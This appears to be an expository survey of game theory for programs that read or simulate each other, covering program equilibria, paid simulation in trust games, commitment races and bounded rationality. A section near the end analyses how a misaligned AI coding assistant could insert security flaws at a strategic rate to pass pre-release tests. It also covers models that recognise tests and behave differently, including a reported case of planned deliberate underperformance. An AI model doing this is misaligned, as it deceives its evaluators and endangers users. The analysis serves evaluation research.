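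The argument covers only modal programs. Suppose a player instead uses a program that compares its opponent's code with stored copies of FairBot and PrudentBot, cooperates if it finds a match and defects otherwise. FairBot and PrudentBot can both prove enough about this program to cooperate with it, and it also exploits CooperateBot. Before charges it earns 2 + ε, as much as PrudentBot. If the charge for comparing code is less than 2ε, a player gains by switching to this program and the equilibrium fails. However, the program is as brittle as CliqueBot and works only if the player knows exactly how the opponent's programs are written.

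Garrabrant also believes that mutual defection is the only pure-strategy equilibrium among all modal programs, but has not proved it. It would follow if every program of depth *n* that cooperates with another program of depth *n* also cooperates with some program of depth *n* − 1. The online discussion *Is there only one FairBot?* gives an example, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. This program has depth 2 and cooperates with itself. By Löb's theorem it also cooperates with FairBot, so a player facing it can switch to FairBot, which has depth 1, and still get cooperation.

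### Worse equilibria and higher charges

Two other equilibria give each player a payoff of only 1. In one, both players always choose DefectBot. In the other, they choose DefectBot with probability 1 − ε and FairBot with probability ε. FairBot then meets another FairBot just often enough for the gains from cooperation to offset the payoff it loses by reading the other program.

Garrabrant shows that if ε is below 1/4, the only equilibria among the four programs are these two and the one with a payoff of 2 − ε. The main step is showing that no player will mix CooperateBot with DefectBot. Those two have equal payoffs only if the opponent chooses FairBot exactly half the time, and then PrudentBot does better than either.

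Between 1/4 and 1/3, PrudentBot's charge is high enough for all four programs to appear together. A commenter on Garrabrant's work proposed the probabilities 1 − 3ε for DefectBot, ε for CooperateBot, ½ for FairBot and 2ε − ½ for PrudentBot. With ε = 0.3, these are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and the payoffs are

- DefectBot: 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6,
- CooperateBot: 0 + 0.6 + 1 + 0 = 1.6,
- FairBot: 0.1 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.6,
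- PrudentBot: 0.1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.6.

In general each program earns 1 + 2ε, so this is an equilibrium among the four. The payoff is less than 2 − ε until ε reaches 1/3, where DefectBot's probability falls to zero and the two equilibria become the same. The commenter had not shown that this remains an equilibrium when every modal program is allowed, but Garrabrant's argument also applies here. PrudentBot still does as well as possible against each opponent before charges are deducted, and a depth-1 program that exploits CooperateBot still loses FairBot's cooperation, and so loses more than it gains.

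The same equations give one more equilibrium when the charge ε is between 1/4 and 1/2. Players choose DefectBot with probability ε, CooperateBot with probability ½ − ε and FairBot with probability ½, and each earns 2 − 2ε. Cooperation can therefore continue, at a lower level, when the charge is too high for the equilibrium in which each player earns 2 − ε. At a charge of 1/3, each player still earns 1.67 in that equilibrium. Just above 1/3 it no longer exists, and each player earns about 1.33 in the equilibrium without PrudentBot.

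When ε is above 1/2, mutual defection is the only outcome left among the four programs. PrudentBot's charge is then more than 1, the most it could gain over DefectBot. Without PrudentBot, FairBot is worth choosing only if the opponent chooses DefectBot and FairBot with probability at least ε each. If DefectBot is less likely than that, CooperateBot is better than FairBot, and if FairBot is less likely than that, DefectBot is better. Both conditions cannot hold when ε is above 1/2, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. Once FairBot is gone too, DefectBot always does better than CooperateBot.

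### What should the charge measure?

A penalty based on depth doesn't reflect how much work each layer takes. FairBot loses ε for reading CooperateBot, which can be a single line of code, and the same ε for reading another FairBot. Another commenter objected that the penalty should grow with the length of the opponent's program, the length of the proof, or the time it takes to find the proof. Critch builds something similar into his programs, which search through longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer.

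The equilibrium does not require the same charge for each layer. Suppose FairBot's charge is *a* and PrudentBot's is a larger amount *b*. CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot then each earn 2 − *a* when CooperateBot has probability *b* − *a* and PrudentBot has probability *a*/2. DefectBot earns less as long as 2*b* − *a* is below 1. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.3, players choose CooperateBot 29% of the time and PrudentBot 0.5% of the time, and earn 1.99. PrudentBot's charge doesn't affect what anyone earns, because a higher charge is offset by more CooperateBots to exploit. If charges are small but vary with the opponent, the charge for checking a FairBot matters most, since nearly every opponent is one.

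A charge for the size of a player's own program would probably preserve the equilibrium too, since PrudentBot is naturally longer than FairBot and FairBot is longer than CooperateBot. In other games such a charge can be wasteful. *Program equilibria and complexity* (Vartiainen, 2007) states without proof that when programs read each other in matching pennies, both players' payoffs approach −1 as the charge per unit of size shrinks to zero. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so the shortfall must come from the charges for larger programs. In a game where both players want to coordinate, their payoffs instead approach the best possible.

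Proof length may change which programs cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot only if it can prove that FairBot's search for a proof about DefectBot fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a search has failed can be longer than any proof the search considered. If PrudentBot's two tests have the same limit on proof length, whether it cooperates with FairBot or with itself depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

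If the proof doesn't fit within the second test's limit, PrudentBot defects against all four programs, which DefectBot does without incurring a charge. The equilibrium with payoff 2 − ε then disappears. But the equilibrium that mixes DefectBot, CooperateBot and FairBot now exists at any charge below 1/2, because no working PrudentBot can disrupt it. At ε = 0.1 its payoff is 1.8, compared with 1.9 in the lost equilibrium. A longer limit for the second test could restore PrudentBot, but it would incur any additional charge for the longer search.

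Running time is the least favourable measure. If proofs are written with ten different symbols, a program that tries every possible proof of 20 symbols has 10²⁰ candidates to check. Fortnow suggests a discount of about 10⁻¹² per step, which over that many steps reduces any payoff to practically nothing, so a player would do far better to defect at once. Duclaux and colleagues prove mathematically what these searches would find instead of running them. Checking an existing proof is much faster than searching for one. A small ε is therefore more plausible for players who already have the proof, or a quick way to construct it, than for players who meet an unfamiliar program and have to start from nothing.

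## Theory: paying to simulate the other player before trusting it

A player can often find out what an unfamiliar program does much faster by running it than by proving something about it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can simulate the other for a fee. If a lack of trust is all that prevents cooperation, a low enough fee lets both players gain, although some betrayal remains. In other games, the option to simulate can leave one or both players worse off.

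### A trust game with a fee for looking

Ann has $100,000 in savings that earn nothing. Bob's company offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant does its job, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bob split. But Bob could have programmed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob betrays |
|---|---|---|
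| **Ann trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Ann walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Walking out is Ann's safe option. Trusting Bob is better for her only if he betrays her less than 20% of the time, but if there is any chance she will trust him, he does better by betraying her. She therefore walks out in every equilibrium, and both miss a gain of 25.

Suppose Bob now shares the assistant's code, and Ann can pay a programmer *c* to simulate it and tell her exactly what it will do. She then makes her best response, which is to trust a program that will cooperate and walk out on one that won't. This adds a row to the table:

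| | Bob cooperates | Bob betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann simulates** | 25 − *c*, 25 | −*c*, 0 |

Bob has to choose the program without knowing whether Ann will simulate it. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the program cannot tell a simulation from the real game, and that the simulation predicts even the program's random choices.

### The value of looking first

The value of information of simulating is the amount Ann can expect to gain, before the fee, from learning Bob's action before she chooses her own. Let π(*b*) be the probability that Bob plays action *b*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) Ann's payoff when she plays *a* against it. Then the value of information is

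*V* = Σ_*b* π(*b*) max_*a* *u*(*a*, *b*) − max_*a* Σ_*b* π(*b*) *u*(*a*, *b*).

The first term is what she expects if she sees Bob's action and then replies. The second is the most she can expect if she knows only his probabilities.

If Ann mixes simulating with other actions in equilibrium, *V* must equal *c*. Simulating earns her *V* − *c* more than her best alternative, so she would never simulate if *V* were below *c* and would always simulate if *V* were above it.

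Suppose Bob betrays with probability *d* in the trust game. If Ann sees his choice first, she expects 25(1 − *d*). If she doesn't, she expects 25 − 125*d* from trusting or gets 0 by walking out. Trusting is better when *d* is below 20%, so seeing his choice is worth 100*d*. Above 20%, walking out is better and seeing his choice is worth 25(1 − *d*), which falls as *d* rises. The value therefore peaks at 20, when *d* is 20%.

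### Solving the game

Let the fee be 7. Ann can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always cooperate and she would have nothing to learn. If she mixes simulating with trusting blindly, both must earn her the same amount on average. Simulating saves her 100 whenever Bob would betray her, which happens with probability *d*, so 100*d* = 7 and Bob betrays 7% of the time. Trusting blindly earns her 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, and simulating earns her 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25. Walking out without simulating earns 0, so she never does that.

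Bob must be indifferent too, or he would always make the same choice. Cooperating earns him 25 whether Ann simulates or not. Betraying earns him 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Both choices have an expected payoff of 25 when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, and simulates the other 5/6 of the time.

The same calculation works for other fees:

| Fee | Bob betrays | Ann simulates | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
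|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | 20% or more | never | 0 | 0 |

If the fee rises above 20, it exceeds the most the information can be worth to Ann, so she takes the safe option and Bob loses 25. Bob therefore has a strong interest in keeping the fee below 20, but in this equilibrium he gains nothing from lowering it further.

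At a fee of 7, Ann earns 8.75 less than the 25 she would get from a reliable partner. Simulation fees account for about 5.8 of this loss. She loses another 1.5 or so to betrayals when she trusts Bob without simulating him, and about the same when she simulates him, finds that he would betray her, and walks out with no profit.

### Cheaper simulation, but no more of it

In this equilibrium, Ann simulates 5/6 of the time at every fee between 0 and 20, and a lower fee changes Bob's behaviour rather than hers. Her probabilities don't depend on the fee because they have to keep Bob indifferent, and his payoffs don't include it. His probabilities have to keep her indifferent, so when the fee falls, his behaviour must make simulation less valuable to her.

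How often Ann simulates Bob depends instead on how much he could gain by betraying her. If he could gain 250 rather than 150, she could trust him without simulating him only 10% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in every simulation game. As the fee changes, the simulator's strategy stays constant and the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of fees where the equilibrium can change abruptly. If Ann and Bob are trying to meet at one of *n* cafés, there can be at least 2^*n* such fees.

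The trust game also keeps its old equilibrium, in which Bob betrays and Ann walks out. If Bob is certain to betray, Ann learns nothing by simulating him, and since she never trusts him, he can't gain by cooperating. At a fee of 7, she walks out without simulating as long as he betrays at least 72% of the time, because simulating then gives her at most a 28% chance of gaining 25, which is worth no more than the fee. Simulation makes cooperation possible, but the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

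If someone paid Ann to simulate Bob, so that her cost *c* was negative, simulating would always be her best action. Bob would in effect move first, with Ann watching, so he would cooperate. But in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) doubt that Bob could get this result by paying her himself, because she would be tempted to do a careless analysis and keep some of the money.

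### Who gains from simulation

Simulation helps in the trust game because it partly makes up for Bob's inability to commit to cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium without simulation if Bob could commit to an action and Ann could see it before choosing hers. They prove that if the fee is low enough, simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any of those. In that equilibrium, Bob mostly plays the action he would have committed to, and deviates with a probability proportional to the fee. The proof assumes that when Ann has several equally good replies, Bob doesn't care which one she picks.

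In zero-sum games, only the simulator can gain from simulation. Suppose Bob picks a number from 1 to 10 and Ann guesses it, winning 1 from him if she is right and losing 1 to him if she is wrong. Without simulation, she loses 0.8 on average. If she can pay 1 to learn the number, she always does so and breaks even, while Bob goes from winning 0.8 on average to losing 1. As in the hidden-coin game, the two players together lose the fee.

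More surprisingly, simulation can harm the player who has the option to use it:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Ann plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Ann does, so without simulation he plays left and she plays down, which gives him 1 and her 2. If she were certain to see his move first, he would play right, because she would reply with up and he would get 2. With a fee of 0.2, in one equilibrium Bob plays right 90% of the time, and Ann simulates half the time and plays up otherwise. She gets 0.9 and he gets 2. Bob gains from being predictable, and Ann would be better off if everyone knew that she couldn't simulate him. The equilibrium where Bob plays left and Ann plays down still exists at this fee, but it disappears if someone subsidises simulation.

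The ability to simulate can leave both players worse off if cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose Ann invites Bob to start a business with her. If he accepts, each earns 100, and he puts his share in an account with a random four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and Ann goes to jail if she guesses wrong, so she doesn't try. But if she can simulate Bob's choice of password, she can rob him, which leaves her with 200, minus the fee for simulating, and him with −10. If the fee is below 100, she earns more by robbing him than by cooperating, so Bob refuses and both get 0.

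When the fee *c* is positive, Bob sometimes accepts. If he always refused, Ann would have no reason to pay for simulation, and he could then safely accept. In equilibrium he accepts with probability *c*/100, and Ann simulates 10/11 of the time. At a fee of 10, he accepts one time in ten, and his expected payoff is 0 while hers is 10. Each would get 100 if simulation were impossible.

### When the best fee is in between

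Kovařík and colleagues combine the business partnership with an unfair guessing game to show that players sometimes need a simulation fee that is neither zero nor prohibitive. After Ann decides to trust Bob, he chooses which game they play. In the guessing game, Ann wins 150 from Bob if she has simulated his choice and almost certainly loses 150 to him if she hasn't. Either player can walk out at the start, leaving both with 0.

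If simulation is impossible, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Ann walks out. If simulation is free, Ann would win the guessing game and rob Bob in the partnership, so he walks out. A fee just above 100 is too high to make robbing a partner worthwhile, but low enough that Ann can still use simulation to protect herself in the guessing game.

At a fee of 101, Bob picks the guessing game one time in 200. (Kovařík and colleagues give one in 400, but Ann's payoffs from trusting and simulating are equal at one in 200.) If Bob again gets −10 when Ann robs him, she simulates about 26% of the time, and her expected payoff is about 99 and his about 71. Both players gain at any fee between 100 and 180, but above 180 Ann walks out.

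Deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the old ones is co-NP-hard, so there is probably no quick test that works for every game. The problem is much easier for typical games, in which no two payoffs are equal. If the fee is low enough, a program can find all the equilibria of such a game in time proportional to the size of its payoff table. In these equilibria, each player uses at most two actions.

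### Programs with private coins

So far, Ann could learn exactly what Bob's program would do by simulating it. If the program uses randomness that she can't copy, she can learn only the probability of each action. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) show that such randomness eliminates cooperation in the trust game, however small the simulation fee.

Suppose Bob submits a program that cooperates 81% of the time. Ann simulates it and learns the percentage. Trusting it still earns her 0.81 × 25 − 0.19 × 100 = 1.25 on average, so she trusts it. The fee doesn't affect this decision because she has already paid it. Bob expects 48.75, almost twice what a fully cooperative program would earn him. He can reduce the rate to 80%, where trusting earns her nothing on average, but then she can't recover the fee, so she walks out without simulating. Simulation fails in the same way in any game where Bob sees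 Ann's move before he makes his own.

It can work if Ann has the option of trusting Bob only partly. Kovařík and colleagues use slightly different payoffs, shown here with Ann's choices across the top and her payoff still first:

| | Ann trusts fully | Ann trusts partly | Ann walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Bob betrays** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

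Ann prefers full to partial trust only if the program cooperates at least 15/17 (88.2%) of the time. Bob now has a reason not to go below that rate, because he would lose her full trust. At exactly 15/17, trusting still earns her 5.9 on average, so she can pay a simulation fee below that amount and keep a positive payoff.

With a simulation fee of 2, Bob submits the mostly cooperative 88.2% program 92% of the time. In the remaining 8% of cases, he submits a program that always betrays. Ann simulates 31% of the time, and she then fully trusts the first program or walks out on the second. The rest of the time, she gives partial trust without simulating. Ann's expected payoff is 3.4 and Bob's is 17.2. Both would get nothing if simulation were unavailable.

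Private randomness can also make simulation useful. In the password game, simulation would tell Ann only that Bob's password is random, so his account is safe. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct a game in which learning Bob's probabilities makes a better outcome possible for both players, but learning his exact action doesn't. In other models, the simulator learns something between the probabilities and the exact action. In Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv's espionage games, for example, a player pays for an unreliable signal of the other's action.

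### When both players can simulate

Two programs that simulate each other would run forever, but in 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting move. Two such programs always cooperate, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every program above it copies that move.

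In the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, always defecting against this program earns 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 from cooperating if ε is below ½. This assumes that running the other program is free. If there is a fee, Ann can avoid it by switching to a program that always cooperates without running Bob's, and she still gets 2. Bob then gains by defecting, so cooperation breaks down, as it does between programs that look for proofs.

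In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the players instead watch the same simulation. Before two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a device simulates them in the same situation and shows both programs what their simulated copies do. Only the real actions affect payoffs.

A single simulation doesn't help. Programs that have observed it must be the real ones, and nobody will react to their choice, so they defect. The simulated programs must therefore be able to observe a simulation too, as must the programs inside that simulation, and so on. To prevent an endless chain, the device runs each further simulation only with probability *p*. A program that has observed a simulation may then be inside another one.

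The pair in the deepest simulation acts first, having seen nothing. The pair above sees what they did and acts next, and the real pair acts last. This is like a repeated game in which another round follows with probability *p* and only the last round counts. The chance that the last round comes after exactly *k* others is *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). That round has the same weight in an infinitely repeated game with discount factor *p*, once the weights are scaled to sum to 1. So any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

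Cooperation can therefore rest on the threat of punishment, as in a repeated game. Suppose both programs cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. A program that is considering defecting is real with probability 1 − *p*, and then it gains 1 by defecting. With probability *p* it is in a simulation, so the real programs will see the defection and both defect, and its real counterpart loses 1. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever *p* is ½ or more. The number of simulations a program has already watched makes no difference, because it is no evidence of how many levels of simulation are above the program.

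Kovarik and colleagues leave the cost of simulation to later work, but a fee need not undermine cooperation here. The device runs automatically, so a player who has agreed to use it can't skip the simulation to save money. At *p* = ½, it runs one simulation on average. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 more than mutual defection, so both gain from using the device if each pays less than 1 per simulation.

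A fixed limit on the number of simulations is more damaging. Suppose each of the first three simulations goes ahead with probability 0.8 and no more are allowed. The real programs then observe all three 51% of the time. When they do, they can infer that they are real, so they defect, and by backward induction all the other programs defect too.

Even without a limit, the device doesn't guarantee a good outcome. As *p* approaches 1, almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others can force on it becomes possible in equilibrium, including very unfair ones. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues still expect the device to help in practice, because each player would have to agree to use it and would do so only if it expected to gain.

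### Programs that recognise a simulation

All these results require that a program behave the same way in a simulation as in reality. Ann also has to know that the code Bob shows her is the code he will use.

In simple settings, a program may have no way to detect whether it is being simulated. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who each send a program to a trusted third party. Each program receives a list of the donations made in earlier simulations and outputs a number between 0 and 100,000. If the software has no security holes, nothing in the input reveals whether the output will lead to a real donation. But if the programs had to pay through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems to hide the simulation.

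In the trust game, even unreliable recognition can prevent cooperation. Suppose Bob can write a program that recognises a simulation with probability *w* and cooperates when it does, but otherwise betrays Ann. Even if she simulates every time, this program earns him 150*w* on average. If *w* is above 1/6, that is more than the 25 he earns with an honest program, so he prefers the deceptive program whatever she does, and she walks out even if simulation is free. If *w* is only 0.1 and the fee is 7, cooperation survives. Ann simulates 93% of the time, Bob betrays her 7.8% of the time, and her payoff is 15.3, down from 16.25 when he can't recognise simulations.

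Developers who test an AI system before releasing it face a similar problem. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a coding assistant that a company tests 1,000 times and then uses 10,000 times if it passes every test. If a bad assistant inserted security flaws in a fixed 1% of its work, it would pass less than once in 20,000 attempts. One that chooses its rate strategically is harder to catch. Suppose it can't recognise tests, doesn't remember them, and gains only from the flaws it inserts after release. It does best by inserting a flaw with probability *d*, chosen to maximise

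(1 − *d*)^1000 × 10,000*d*.

The solution is *d* = 1/1001. The assistant then passes the tests 37% of the time and inserts about ten flaws after release. The tests catch it the other 63% of the time, and they also make it behave well almost all the time if it passes.

Fewer tests are enough if good behaviour has some value to the assistant. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes such problems, with repeated tests and several types of task, among its benchmarks for algorithms. A misaligned agent gets 10 for misbehaving after release, 1 for behaving well and 0 if a test catches it. With exactly *n* tests and one type of task, its best strategy is to misbehave with probability (9 − *n*)/(9*n* + 9). That is 44% with one test, 17% with three and zero with nine or more, at which point the agent always behaves well and gets 1.

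These calculations no longer hold if the system can recognise a test. By 2025, some language models could sometimes do so. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 planned to answer biology questions wrongly because a high score would block its release. It then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics, and gave the right answers.

A system that always recognises tests can pass them all and misbehave after release, so its test results don't show how it will behave then. If it only sometimes finds a clue, the value of more testing depends on where the clues appear. When tests often contain clues that they are tests, and real use rarely contains clues that it is real, the absence of a clue suggests that the task is real. The system may then misbehave whenever it sees no clue, and more tests can improve the chance of catching it. But when real use often has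 a feature that no test could reproduce, the system can behave well until it sees that feature, and so pass every test, however many the company runs.

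## Theory: players who gain by computing less

A faster computer can leave a player in a game worse off, because the other players may act differently once they know she has it. It can't harm someone who faces a problem alone, because she can leave it switched off.

### A demand game against a predictor

Ann and Bob each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the amount they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. Any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 form a Nash equilibrium, so equilibrium alone doesn't determine how they split the money.

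Suppose Bob can predict Ann perfectly. Ann can't simulate Bob, but she knows that he will foresee her number and choose his best response. If she writes 9, the most he can get is $1, so he writes 1. She therefore writes 9, and they receive $9 and $1. She doesn't write 10 because Bob would then get nothing whatever he wrote, and would have no reason to write 0.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) credit this game to Slepnev and raise it as a difficulty for updateless decision theory, a proposed rule under which an agent chooses a whole policy instead of one action at a time. A powerful predictor that follows this rule writes 1, and they find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose by predicting better.

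Bob loses because he bases his number on his prediction of Ann's, while hers doesn't depend on his. A commenter in the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the same thing would happen if Ann showed Bob her number and left the room. Another says that a car with a rock on its accelerator beats any driver at chicken, the game in which two cars head for each other and the driver who swerves loses. If Bob could convince Ann that he would write 5 whatever he predicted, she would write 5 too, and he would get $5 instead of $1.

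This can happen even if Bob's predictions are imperfect. In a smaller version, the numbers run from 0 to 3 and Ann chooses between 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns her 1 whether Bob writes 1 or 2. Writing 2 earns her 2 if Bob foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if he wrongly expects a 1 and writes 2. If he is right with probability *p*, writing 2 earns her 2*p* on average, so it is better whenever he is right more than half the time.

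### What a lower computation cost is worth

*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman 2013) uses a version of machine games to study what a player gains when its computation costs fall. In a one-person problem, the gain is never negative, because no option's payoff falls, so the best available payoff can't fall either. David Blackwell similarly proved that someone who decides alone never loses by learning more, as long as the information is free.

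Both results can fail in games. Seeman cites work by Hirshleifer and by Kamien, Tauman and Zamir in which having more information lowers a player's equilibrium payoff. Neyman showed that this cannot happen if the other players don't know about the new information, because the harm comes from how they react to it.

In Seeman's main example, Ann and Bob each have to decide whether to factor a large number:

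| | Bob factors | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann factors** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann doesn't** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Bob has a quantum computer that factors at no cost, and Ann has an ordinary one that can't factor at all. Since Ann is certain not to factor, Bob has to, and Ann gets 3 while Bob gets 1. If someone gives Ann a quantum computer, this remains an equilibrium, but two others appear. In one, Ann factors and Bob doesn't. In the other, each factors with probability 11/13. Ann gets only 1 in both. Seeman judges a change by the player's worst equilibrium, and by that standard Ann should refuse the gift. A more optimistic player might expect the old equilibrium to continue and so have no reason to refuse.

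In another of Seeman's examples, the player is certain to lose. The table shows Ann's payoffs from playing up with and without a computation charge of 2.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays up, charged** | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Ann plays up, free** | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann plays down** | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

With the charge, down is better for Ann whatever Bob does. Bob therefore plays left, and they get 3 and 1. Without the charge, up is always better for her, so Bob plays right and they get 0 and 2. Ann never paid the charge, yet removing it takes 3 from her and cuts the joint payoff from 4 to 2. (Seeman describes the change as a subsidy for playing up, which alters Ann's payoffs in the same way.)

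Seeman uses the same reasoning to explain free riding. Two students work separately on ten questions, and both get a point for every question that either of them solves. The effort of solving a question takes 0.1 points off a student's payoff, but the weaker student loses 1.1 points for each question after the seventh. The weaker student will therefore never solve more than seven, so the stronger one solves all ten and gets 9, while the weaker one does nothing and gets 10. If they were equally able, there would be another equilibrium in which the other student does all the work and gets 9.

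Lower costs can't hurt a player in a two-player constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to the same total. Ann's equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees her equilibrium payoff whatever Bob does. If none of her payoffs falls, that strategy guarantees at least as much as before, so no new equilibrium can give her less. Seeman shows that this remains true if Ann's costs depend on her action but Bob's don't. Lower costs can hurt Ann when both players' costs depend on their actions. In one example, removing Ann's costs lowers her equilibrium payoff from 2.5 to 2 and Bob's from 1 to 0.5.

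### Racing to commit

If committing to a choice is an advantage, both players may want to commit before they have thought about each other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers players who judge an action only by its expected consequences. Such a player gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, and threatens anyone who seems likely to give in. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms to the one still deciding.

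Whether a player moves "first" here depends on how much it has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. In the demand game, Ann moves first even if Bob writes his number a year before she does, because he has already worked out what hers will be.

Both players may commit without knowing what the other has committed to. If Ann and Bob both write 9, both get nothing. Even commitments made purely in self-defence can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing unfair demands but use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain.

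For example, suppose Bob can gain at most 10 from an agreement, and at most 20 minus twice what Ann gains. The Nash solution gives Ann 5 and Bob 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.67. If Bob has committed to punishing any offer that gives him less than 10, and Ann any offer that gives her less than 6.67, no agreement satisfies both.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent players may fail to foresee such clashes and avoid them with better commitments, because they have to commit before they have done that thinking. They weigh the benefits of thinking longer, but each gains by committing earlier than would be best for them jointly. He expects the problem to be worse for AI systems than for people, because an AI can bind itself by altering its own code. He is not certain that the problem is serious, and his argument is informal, with no model of how long players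 would think before committing.

### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from 2025, disputes that players are under time pressure to commit. It argues that a commitment has no influence on another player until that player reads it, for example by simulating the program that made it. Each side can therefore think for as long as it likes, as long as it settles its own commitment before looking at the other's. The only other limit is that a player must stop before it has used so much computation that nobody else has the computing power to simulate it.

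Players who commit without looking may still ask for too much, so the post proposes graded penalties. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so an overlap of two points destroys six. If both demand *d*%, each ends up with (200 − 3*d*)%, which is 20% when both ask for 60% and nothing when both ask for two thirds. But without the extra half-point penalty, a player could ask for 70% and still be sure of 49% against an opponent who asked for 51%.

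Some opponents, like the rock on the accelerator, are so simple that nobody needs to simulate them, which is a challenge for the post's argument. The post dismisses them as either powerless or the creations of more intelligent players, who had to choose their ultimatum before knowing how others would respond. One commenter also argues that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, so nobody gains by becoming one if players refuse consistently.

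The post's author later acknowledged a possibly fatal flaw. A player could refuse ultimatums in general but give in to anyone who committed without being able to know about this exception. The exception would avoid some costly fights without encouraging anyone to commit early, since it applies only to those who didn't know about it. But players who commit in ignorance would then win after all. Players might also imagine each other accurately enough to be influenced before they settle on a commitment.

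Another proposal in this debate is to refuse greedy demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If Bob foresees a 9, he could write 1 with a probability slightly below 5/9 and a larger number otherwise. Ann would then average slightly less than $5 by writing 9, so she would do better by writing 5. This works only if she knows his policy and responds to it. If she writes 9 anyway, Bob averages about $0.56 instead of $1. They must also agree that an even split is fair, or each may punish demands the other considers reasonable.

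*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) distinguishes prisoner's dilemmas from bargaining, which helps to explain why the problem is so hard to solve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can commit to cooperating if the other does, as some of the programs that read each other do. In bargaining, there are several efficient outcomes, and a conditional commitment doesn't settle which one to aim for when the players disagree, as they may.

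### Learning what one can't work out

Standard decision theory gives little guidance to the players in these arguments, who can't foresee every consequence of what they know. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard of rationality for such players. An agent faces a long sequence of decisions, and for each one it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

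The agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the action it recommends. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

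Suppose the agent faces a version of Savage's bet in every round. It can take a sure 0.6 or bet on a remote binary digit of π and receive 1 or 0. The new standard requires the agent to consider the hypothesis that recommends the sure option and predicts a reward of 0.6, but not to compute the digit. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore settle at 0.6 or more, and its average reward must be at least as high. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it can earn that much only by almost always taking the sure payoff. The same argument shows that the agent learns to earn at least as much, on average, as any safe option it can quickly identify.

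Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The winner determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances, which give it further chances to bid. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the same amount isn't enough.

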